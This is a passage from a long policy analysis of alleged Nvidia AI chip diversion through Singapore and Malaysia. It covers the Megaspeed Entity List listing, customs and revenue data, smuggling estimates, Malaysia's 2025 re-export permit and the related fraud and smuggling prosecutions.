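The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their own timeline in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. They said that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

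Speedmatrix's order for 249 GB300 racks is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia's decision. A "no sell" list can stop Nvidia's own sales, but a server maker may still have chips to sell or may not know of the ban. Reuters could not establish whether Aivres delivered the racks, so it is unclear whether Nvidia's decision eventually stopped the order. Nvidia now says it is completing its checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to the company.

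Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations continue in both Singapore and the United States. The joint statement promised to pursue any criminal conduct "that may have occurred" and announced no charges against Megaspeed.

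Seventeen months passed between the inspection and any US blacklisting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay and asked whether Nvidia had known its client. President Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been careful not to upset China. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports a wider pattern that fits this explanation. Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List since October 2025 and had held back more than 100 that officials had flagged as security risks. The delay is therefore weak evidence that the case against Megaspeed lacked support.

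### What the Entity List entry covers

BIS listed seven companies on 23 November 2026, all with some link to Megaspeed:

- **Singapore:** Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata, and Apex.
- **Malaysia:** Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International.
- **Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand).

According to 蕃新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026), Malaysia planned to alert data-centre operators to the listings but recognises only two of the three companies listed in the country. The third is probably PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company.

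BIS acted because of a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. It did not find that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them with any US-controlled item.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued within hours that the entry had "ZERO effect" on Nvidia chips. US export rules automatically cover goods made in the United States, but they cover foreign-made goods, such as Nvidia's chips from Taiwan, only under certain conditions. One of these, the foreign direct product rule, extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) reports McGuire's claim that BIS had always explicitly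 applied this rule when it listed other Chinese companies over AI chips. This time BIS left out the footnote that applies the rule. McGuire thought the omission was either a drafting error or deliberate.

BIS rejected that reading, according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The agency's spokesman said it was now unlawful to export advanced AI chips to Megaspeed "even if the chips are produced outside the United States". A Commerce official said BIS did not need the footnote because existing regulations bring all advanced AI chips shipped abroad under US jurisdiction.

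The dispute has less practical effect for Blackwell chips than McGuire's first remark suggests. As he acknowledged, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued a few days earlier, already required licences for advanced chips going to these countries. But BIS reviews those applications case by case, whereas it reviews Entity List applications with a presumption of denial. If McGuire is right, Megaspeed's suppliers would face the easier test. Exporters are likely to follow BIS's reading in any case, because BIS issues the licences and penalises violations.

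*US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) raises the possibility that less powerful chips are a gap in the restrictions. The regulations that the Commerce official cited apply to advanced computing, so a slower chip made in Taiwan might fall outside both those regulations and the Entity List entry.

Megaspeed's unlisted subsidiaries are another gap. Four of the listed companies appear to be subsidiaries of Megaspeed, which had seven at the end of 2024. A rule described by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) would automatically extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones it until 10 January 2027. Until then, a seller could deal with an unlisted Megaspeed subsidiary without breaching the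 Entity List rules, as long as the goods did not go on to a listed one, though the seller would still need any other licence that applied.

Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex has never diverted advanced chips in violation of US restrictions. It says it will use all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls and that the reports about its business lack verifiable evidence.

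### Documented, alleged and unknown

The documentary evidence varies in strength. The pledge to Apex appears in official corporate records that anyone can check. The deposits and server orders appear in internal documents that Reuters reviewed, and neither Megaspeed nor Alibaba answered Reuters' questions about them.

| Question | Documented | Alleged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the chips? | Apex holds security over Speedmatrix equipment; internal records list billions in deposits | Alibaba financed Megaspeed's purchases through Apex | How much Apex paid, and whether US law would treat it as the buyer |
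| Who controls Megaspeed? | Swiftdata has owned it since November 2023 | Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence; China denies it | Whether the ultimate parent is Chinese |
| Who used the chips? | Apex contracted for computing power | Alibaba used chips at a YTL site; YTL denies involvement | The end users and where they were |
| Did chips go to China? | Loan filings describe Blackwell hardware in Shanghai | Megaspeed diverted chips; it denies this | Who sent the Shanghai hardware, and how |

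On 12 November 2026 Tan Yong Pong said that a US law firm would make a full inventory of Megaspeed's GPUs and independently verify the company's compliance. If the firm compared serial numbers in the data centres with the server makers' sales records, it could show whether any machines were missing. It would also need Megaspeed's account logs to find out who had been using the rest.

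## What trade and revenue figures show about chip flows

Customs records suggest that billions of dollars' worth of AI servers have moved from Southeast Asia to China, but they don't give a reliable number of chips. Nvidia's revenue figures are less useful because they are based on the company's direct customers, not on where the machines end up. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad never cross China's border, so estimates of the rental trade depend mostly on press reports and assumptions.

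### How customs agencies classify AI hardware

Customs agencies sort goods by Harmonized System (HS) codes, whose first six digits mean the same thing worldwide. No six-digit code covers only AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 854231 (processor and controller chips) to approximate trade in AI chips and 847180 (miscellaneous computer units) to approximate trade in servers. World imports under the chip code were $304 billion in 2023, about five times Nvidia's revenue from all its products in the year to January 2024, so most of those chips must have been for uses other than AI.

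AI hardware can also fall under code 847150 (processing units) or 847330 (computer parts). The codes for complete machines are all in heading 8471, and Tom's Hardware points out that the codes alone don't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

Trade statistics on chips alone miss chips inside other goods. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but records only 3% of world chip imports. About 10% of the world's chip production enters the country inside phones, computers, dishwashers and other products. Trade statistics likewise count an Nvidia chip that reaches Johor inside a server as part of a computer.

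Traders can also distort trade figures by declaring goods falsely. Malaysian customs officers say that a shipment of AI servers was declared as electric components to avoid detection, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If the officers had missed it, statistics on servers would not have included it.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

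Most AI servers come from Taiwanese manufacturers, so analysts start with Taiwan's export records. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported more GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives the March figure. Both outlets took their numbers from the X user kakashiii111, who compiled them from official Taiwanese data.

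| Taiwan's exports to Malaysia | Value |
|---|---|
| GPUs, all of 2024 | $4.88 billion |
| GPUs, January and February 2025 | About $1.75 billion |
| GPUs, March 2025 | $1.96 billion |
| GPUs, April 2025 | $2.74 billion |
| Computer systems, March 2025 | $1.87 billion (Tom's Hardware) or $2.40 billion (TrendForce) |

The two figures for computer systems differ by more than a quarter, though both supposedly cover the same month. According to Fudzilla (2025), Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of processors from Taiwan in two months, more than in the whole of 2024. That conflicts with the $4.88 billion above unless "processors" covers a narrower group of products. The GPU and computer-system series may also overlap, so adding them together risks double counting.

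The headline percentages are less informative than the dollar amounts. The 3,400% rise compares 2025 with 2023, when the trade was tiny. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose by 55,117% over the same two years, which means they were only about $3.4 million in March 2023.

Buyers had lawful reasons to import so much in early 2025. Johor's data centres were expanding quickly, and the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited most Malaysian buyers' chip imports from May. Demand has since grown almost everywhere. Taiwan's total exports reached a record $82.4 billion in August 2026, 41% more than a year earlier. Business Today's *Taiwan’s Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia’s E&E Sector* (2026) attributes the growth mainly to AI hardware and semiconductors. A new monthly peak in shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia would therefore be weak evidence of diversion,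 and where the hardware goes next matters more.

### Comparing both ends of the trade

Mirror data are two countries' records of the same trade. The exports one country records rarely match the imports the other records. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China.

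Much of that gap arises because Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where it was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. The gap therefore shows that Taiwanese servers reach China through other countries, but it does not show whether they contain restricted chips, since ordinary servers can legally take the same route.

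Malaysia's and China's trade records also disagree. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling would explain the difference well. China does not ban the sale of chips under US export controls, so importers there have little reason to hide them, while exporters in Malaysia may have a strong one.

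Some of the $3.2 billion gap could still have an innocent explanation. If a Malaysian factory sends a server to Hong Kong and a trader there sends it on to China, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, while China may record an import from Malaysia.

The price per unit is a better clue to what the shipments contain. Nanos and colleagues divide the value of servers moving through Indonesia and Malaysia by the number of units and get $350,000 to $450,000. They write that only one type of chip costs $400,000, but that is closer to the price of a whole AI server. Tom's Hardware puts recent Nvidia chips at around $50,000 each, with eight in a typical server. Malaysian customs seized 30 servers in October 2026 worth about $400,000 each, based on the valuation in *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026).

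Licensed sales of H200 chips to China probably don't explain the high average price, because H200 servers in Megaspeed's records cost about $243,000 each. The average is well above that even though it includes some cheaper machines, which suggests Blackwell chips.

Nanos and colleagues value the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents if all were Blackwells. This is the most smuggling the $11 billion could represent, because the customs code includes ordinary servers and only "many" of the shipments went directly into China. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its argument, so outsiders can check only part of it.

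Records of individual shipments can identify the companies involved, but they cover much less of the trade. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner (2025) found six consignments of Nvidia A100 and H100 chips sent to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. They were worth $642,060 in total, less than the price of two AI servers. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, searched six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. It considers its total almost certainly too low.

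### Why Singapore appeared in Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to Singapore in its annual report for the year to January 2025. In one quarter the share was about 22%. Those figures made Singapore look like either one of the world's largest users of AI chips or a very large transit point for them.

The explanation was mostly that Nvidia sorted its revenue by billing address. It said in the same report that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. In August 2025 its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore came from customers based in the United States.

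The shipping figure does not rule out diversion through Singapore. Nvidia's revenue that year was $130.5 billion, and 2% of that is $2.6 billion, enough for more than 50,000 chips at $50,000 each. The first shipping address is also often a server maker's factory, and the finished machines can go anywhere from there.

Nvidia has since switched to reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. This avoids crediting Singapore with an American company's purchases, but it still doesn't show where the chips run. For example, revenue from a chip that Microsoft buys for a data centre in Johor counts as American.

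The three methods would reveal little about the chips that INF Tech used in Jakarta. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, an American server maker, so revenue by headquarters would assign them to the United States. The billing address would be wherever Aivres received its invoice, and the shipping address wherever it took delivery. Nvidia's accounts would not normally include what Indosat paid for the racks or what INF Tech paid in rent.

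### Estimating chips from the outside of a building

Epoch AI avoids trade records altogether when it estimates the size of a data centre. For DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Epoch AI worked roughly as follows:

1. It used satellite and drone images to identify the cooling equipment and to judge when each building was complete.
2. It estimated how much heat the equipment could remove, which gives the approximate IT power.
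3. It compared the result with company statements. DayOne had reported 390 MW in service across its Johor sites in January 2026, and Epoch AI assigned 240 MW of live capacity to the newer part of Nusajaya.
4. It chose the chips that were probably available when each building opened, then used their power consumption and speed to calculate H100-equivalents.

The power estimate is much more certain than the type of chip, because cooling equipment is visible and a company's statement can confirm the scale. Epoch AI's figure of 584,000 H100-equivalents assumes that the newer buildings use B300s. If the whole 473 MW ran H100s at the density Epoch AI estimates for the first two buildings, the total would be about 320,000. It would be lower still if some of the power ran ordinary servers, though Epoch AI left out the oldest buildings partly because the later phase was reportedly the first in the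 region to support large-scale AI computing.

### Converting one month's imports into megawatts

One can roughly estimate the number of chips shipped in March 2025 by starting with Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia and subtracting a guessed share for ordinary machines. Very little of this trade existed two years earlier, which suggests that most of it was AI servers, but cloud companies were also buying ordinary servers for their new sites.

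The number of chips is the remaining value divided by the cost per chip, including the chip's share of the server. Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per chip, and its H100 servers about $30,000 per chip, while newer chips cost around $50,000. Each chip and its share of the server need roughly 1.4 to 1.5 kilowatts.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems imported | $1.87 billion | $2.1 billion | $2.40 billion |
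| Share that is AI servers | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Cost per chip | $50,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| **Chips** | **About 19,000** | **About 42,000** | **About 80,000** |
| Power per chip | 1.4 kW | 1.4 kW | 1.5 kW |
| **IT power needed** | **About 26 MW** | **About 59 MW** | **About 120 MW** |

Johor's live capacity grew from about 400 MW to 897 MW during 2025, or about 41 MW a month. March's imports needed well under one month of that growth at the low estimate, nearly one and a half months at the middle estimate and almost three months at the high estimate.

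A longer period smooths out single large deliveries. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs from January to April 2025, which under the middle assumptions is about 129,000 chips needing 180 MW. Johor added an average of about 165 MW every four months that year. The two power figures are close, but the uncertainty in the import estimate is far larger than the difference between them. If the GPU series did not already include the computer systems, the imports would have needed considerably more power.

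### What a shortfall could mean

If imports clearly exceeded the number of chips Malaysia's live data centres could hold, the excess chips might still be waiting to be installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that chips can take time to install and bring online after delivery. At the middle estimate, a three-month wait would leave about 126,000 chips in Malaysia but outside any live data centre.

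Other chips might have left the country legally, in finished server racks sent to the United States or any other permitted buyer. According to TrendForce (2025), the server maker Wiwynn has assembled racks in Johor since 2023, and Super Micro's newer plant there can ship up to 5,000 racks a month. The 42,000 chips in the middle estimate would fill fewer than 600 racks of 72 chips each, about an eighth of what the Super Micro plant can ship in a month.

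Recording errors can create a shortfall too. If a server leaves Malaysia for repair and returns, it counts as an import twice. A clerk may choose the wrong code, or a company may declare one value for parts and another for the finished machine that contains them.

Imports and capacity could also match exactly even if people were smuggling chips, because some live capacity holds ordinary servers or nothing at all. National totals are too coarse to show whether smuggling is happening.

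A count at one company's sites is more useful. A Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is hard to explain by customs codes. Some of the uncatalogued GPUs may have been in storage, in transit or at sites Nvidia had not visited, and Megaspeed denies diverting any. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

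### Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers have mostly estimated smuggling from reported cases and China's resale market rather than from customs data. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400. The implied total was around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips.

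CNAS combined the listings with press reports in a probabilistic model and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025).

Epoch AI combined two estimates of smuggling. The first starts with publicly alleged cases, discounts them for false allegations and failed attempts, and adds an allowance for undetected smuggling. Its median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, and adds an allowance for chips that buyers bring in without a middleman. Its median is about 700,000.

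| Estimate | Covers | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 GW of chips | None given |

The 1.5 GW would equal about 1 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, and up to 2.7 million if they were all Blackwells. This estimate covers most of a year more than Epoch AI's figure does, so both could be right.

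The other three are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk projected CNAS's estimate forward to 2025, and Epoch AI took its ranges for Chinese sellers largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged that market, the others probably did too.

Two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), also account for nearly 90% of the chips in Epoch AI's count of alleged smuggling cases. Both involve Southeast Asian buyers, and both were still allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate. The estimate of total smuggling depends even more on the share that comes to light. Epoch AI thinks this share is between 10% and 80%, and the estimated total is eight times as high at 10% as at 80%.

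### Estimates of rented computing power

Rented chips are harder to count because customs records assign them to the country where they sit. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from those records that the United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that customs data work fairly well for this purpose because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. But a chip in Johor counts as Malaysian even if engineers in Beijing use it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has a similar limit because it tracks who owns chips, not who uses them.

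*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates upper and lower bounds on how much compute Chinese companies could have rented. For the upper bound, it starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts those that companies keep for themselves, which leaves about 9 million available to rent. The lower bound comes from deals that journalists have confirmed. The upper bound is sound but not very informative, because customers from every other country rent from the same 9 million.

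Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures suggest that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production, plus 660,000 from smuggling. If those totals still held, "almost half" would imply that Chinese companies rented roughly another 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad.

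That is a plausible amount. ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani and the 615 systems in Apex's agreement with Megaspeed would total about 200,000 H100-equivalents if delivered in full. But a single unidentified tenant could change the total substantially. If Chinese companies rent the whole Nusajaya campus, they already have more than 500,000 H100-equivalents there.

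## Malaysia's 2025 permit for re-exporting US chips, and the diversion cases

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send high-performance US AI chips out of or through the country. The rule targets diversion and does not cover the rental trade, because a chip in a Johor data centre does not cross the border when a company in China uses it. There is little public evidence of how often Malaysia has used the permit, and in December 2026 its trade minister complained that the government did not know who was importing the chips.

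### What the permit covers

The trade ministry, MITI, announced the rule in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), with immediate effect. It applies to exports, transhipments (goods that change ships or aircraft in Malaysia) and goods in transit. According to Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, the legal instrument is a directive from Malaysia's Strategic Trade Controller that also covers related technologies.

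MITI based the permit on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law against the spread of weapons. AI chips were not on the Act's list of goods that always need a permit, so MITI used Section 12, its catch-all provision for unlisted goods. Under Section 12, a company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before it moves an item if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the item or use it for a "restricted activity". MITI presented the permit as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the list.

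MITI's statement leaves unclear whether every export of these chips needs a permit. It begins by requiring one for all of them, but the provision it relies on applies only to exporters who know or suspect that the chips will be used for a restricted activity. The Act's restricted activities concern weapons of mass destruction, and selling chips to a Chinese internet company would not obviously qualify. A cautious exporter would apply for a permit every time, which is presumably what MITI wanted.

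Unlike the US rules, the statement also sets no speed threshold for "high-performance" chips. It does not mention servers, although most AI chips are shipped inside them. "US origin" presumably includes chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan to American designs, because otherwise the rule would not cover most of Nvidia's products.

MITI threatened violators with "strict legal action" but listed no penalties. The Act provides for prison terms and for fines that can reach millions of ringgit.

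| What happens to the chips | Malaysian permit needed? |
|---|---|
| A company imports them into Malaysia | No |
| They stay in Johor, and a company in China rents them | No |
| Their owner ships them from Johor to China | Yes |
| They pass through a Malaysian port on the way to another country | Yes |
| A factory in Johor builds them into racks and exports the racks to the United States | Yes, if the rule covers all exports |

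On 12 November 2026, trade minister Johari Ghani confirmed the limits of Malaysian law when reporters asked about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. He said that if such companies buy chips for their own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

### Singapore's fraud case

The best-known case involving Malaysia began with an anonymous tip to the Singapore authorities. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, had gone to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Malay Mail (2025) puts the estimated value of the case at US$390 million.

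Two of the men were executives of the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology company. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025 they falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user. The third man, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company he controlled would keep its servers and lease them out.

Prosecutors have since charged Aperia's chief financial officer, in April 2026, and four companies, in July. The companies are the first corporate defendants in the investigation. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) reports new money-laundering charges against the Aperia executives and an order blocking the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual.

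On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, a director of one company and chief operating officer of another. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight H100s, the 917 would contain about 7,300 chips, roughly 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all chip smuggling into China through 2025. At the price Megaspeed paid for similar machines, they would be worth about $224 million, more than half the estimated value of the case.

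No court has yet decided whether the accusations are true. Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, pleaded not guilty in July, and his lawyer called the charges "misconceived". Aperia also denies wrongdoing (Gao, *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case*). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the three server makers of anything.

The charges concern lies to suppliers because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in a statement about the Megaspeed case, confirms that policy but adds that the government will not tolerate companies using fraud to get around such controls. Prosecutors can therefore win without proving that any chip reached China, but they must prove that the buyers' statements were false, and the evidence for that may be abroad.

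Singapore's police had this difficulty in their separate investigation of Megaspeed, when they tried to find out whether servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia later went somewhere else. The ministry says Super Micro gave them limited cooperation, and that repeated requests to US authorities for help with the company brought little. A Malaysian export permit would create the kind of record the police lacked, but only if the exporter applied for one.

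### The US case over Super Micro servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor with conspiring to divert servers to China. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) values the servers at about $2.5 billion, more than six times the estimate in the Singapore case. The defendants allegedly sold them to a Southeast Asian company and arranged for them to reach Chinese customers (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board*, 2026). Bloomberg's sources later identified the company as OBON, of Bangkok.

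The $2.5 billion covers purchases in 2024 and 2025. In the indictment, prosecutors say that about $510 million of US-assembled systems went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, Converge Digest reports.

This case is further along than Singapore's. In October 2026 the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The Taiwan manager was a fugitive when Fortune (2026) covered the arrests in March, and prosecutors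 had not accused Super Micro itself of wrongdoing.

Sun's plea is stronger evidence than anything yet public in the Singapore case, because a participant has admitted a conspiracy to send servers to China. But neither case tests Malaysia's permit. The alleged Singapore fraud ended in February 2025 and the $510 million of shipments ended in May, both before the rule existed. The servers in the US case also reportedly went through Thailand, where a Malaysian permit would have made no difference.

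### Whether Malaysia has used the permit

There appears to be no public count of permits MITI has granted or refused, or of prosecutions under the rule. MITI has visited data centres where Speedmatrix is a tenant, and it calls the visits routine monitoring. Pinsent Masons, citing the Financial Times, reports that Malaysia has stepped up its monitoring of how data centres use chips and that Nvidia now checks Malaysian buyers more closely.

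The clearest known success is Malaysian customs' seizure of 30 falsely declared AI servers in October 2026. The seizure is evidence that officers inspect some shipments, but it is weak evidence that the permit system works, because customs can act on a false declaration without the permit rule.

MITI's inquiry into Megaspeed suggests that permit records alone cannot show where chips have gone. On 13 November 2026 the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether chips imported by Megaspeed and Speedmatrix had left Malaysia, and whether any such exports were lawful (AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026)). Permit records could show only the exports the companies had declared since July 2025, not earlier shipments or those made by anyone who ignored the rule.

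### The trade agreement of October 2025

Malaysia made a broader promise in the trade agreement it signed with the United States on 26 October 2025, agreeing to align with US unilateral export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. Read broadly, this promise would cover the US rule on rented chips as well as the movement of hardware.

The promise may now carry little weight. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. The ruling removed much of what Malaysia stood to gain from the agreement, though Washington can still impose tariffs under other laws. The permit does not depend on the agreement, since MITI introduced it under Malaysian law three months before the agreement was signed.

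### Malaysia's response in November 2026

The government's position on Megaspeed changed within days. On 10 November Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority" (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Three days later MITI announced its checks with customs and denied ever having cleared the company.

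On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would review whether chips brought into or routed through the country had been re-exported and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) also links to a report that police had been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025. If that report is correct, police were already investigating when the trade minister said he had no reason to investigate Speedmatrix.

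After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's investment authority, MIDA, prepared a notice to every data-centre operator in the country. According to Tan's *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), the notice would advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) calls the notice an order, but Tan's description of it as advice is closer to the official announcement. Operators have good reason to follow it either way, and DayOne is already moving to drop Speedmatrix as a tenant.

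The proposed monitoring law could make more difference in the long run. Johari wants companies planning data centres to disclose who will operate them, where they will be and how many GPUs they will bring in. Inspectors could then compare the declared number with the GPUs on site and ask about any missing. The law would have to cover existing data centres as well as new ones for this to work. Malaysia had 55 in operation in November 2026, out of 117 approved projects.

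Johari also said that Malaysia must make sure restricted chips come in for "domestic use" and not for re-export. The rental trade could continue under Malaysian law if this means the chips must run in Malaysia, but much of the industry would lose its customers if it means they must serve Malaysians. His comments on Speedmatrix suggest the first meaning.

### Enforcing the rules while keeping both customers

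Malaysia lacks some of the basic information it would need to enforce the permit well. Teoh reports that it requires no licence to import AI chips and does not require data centres to tell the government who their end users are. Customs codes do not single out AI servers either, so officials may not know how many chips have arrived, which would make it hard to notice that some have left.

On 1 December Johari told parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips. He argued that Malaysia could not be expected to enforce the controls without knowing who the importers were, The News International reports. The complaint is reasonable, since the US government can demand sales records from Nvidia and American server makers, as it did over Megaspeed. But Malaysia could also collect the names itself by requiring importers to register, which it had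 not done in the 16 months since it introduced the permit.

Poor cooperation between governments makes this harder. Singapore says the Megaspeed servers went on to Malaysia, and that it sought information about them from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions". Yet Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 13 November that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Singapore may have asked informally, or its request may not have reached him.

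Malaysia also has reasons not to investigate too closely. People in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 GW of data-centre capacity, or about 700 MW, serves the Chinese market, according to Teoh. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services, but Malaysian law has no similar limit.

The United States matters at least as much to Malaysia. Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its RM233 billion semiconductor trade with the United States. Investors have also reacted to the threat of US action. YTL Power lost an eighth of its market value in the week the Megaspeed scandal broke, and bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled.

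Anwar said Malaysia would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and producing chips there. That position is compatible with the permit, which restricts where US chips go but not who may build or rent a data centre. It is harder to reconcile with the new US rule. Malaysia asked Washington in November to clarify how the rule's licensing requirements apply to data centres that serve third parties, according to Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), and Johari said operators that want US chips must comply with US regulations.

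In effect, Malaysia uses its own law to control chips crossing its border and leaves Washington to decide which foreigners may use the chips inside the country. This lets the government avoid banning Chinese tenants itself, but it gives up much of its say over an industry it spent years attracting. Singapore has formally kept more distance from US export rules, yet it has charged five people and six companies. A Malaysian prosecution under the permit rule would do more to convince Washington than another promise to enforce it.

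## The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips

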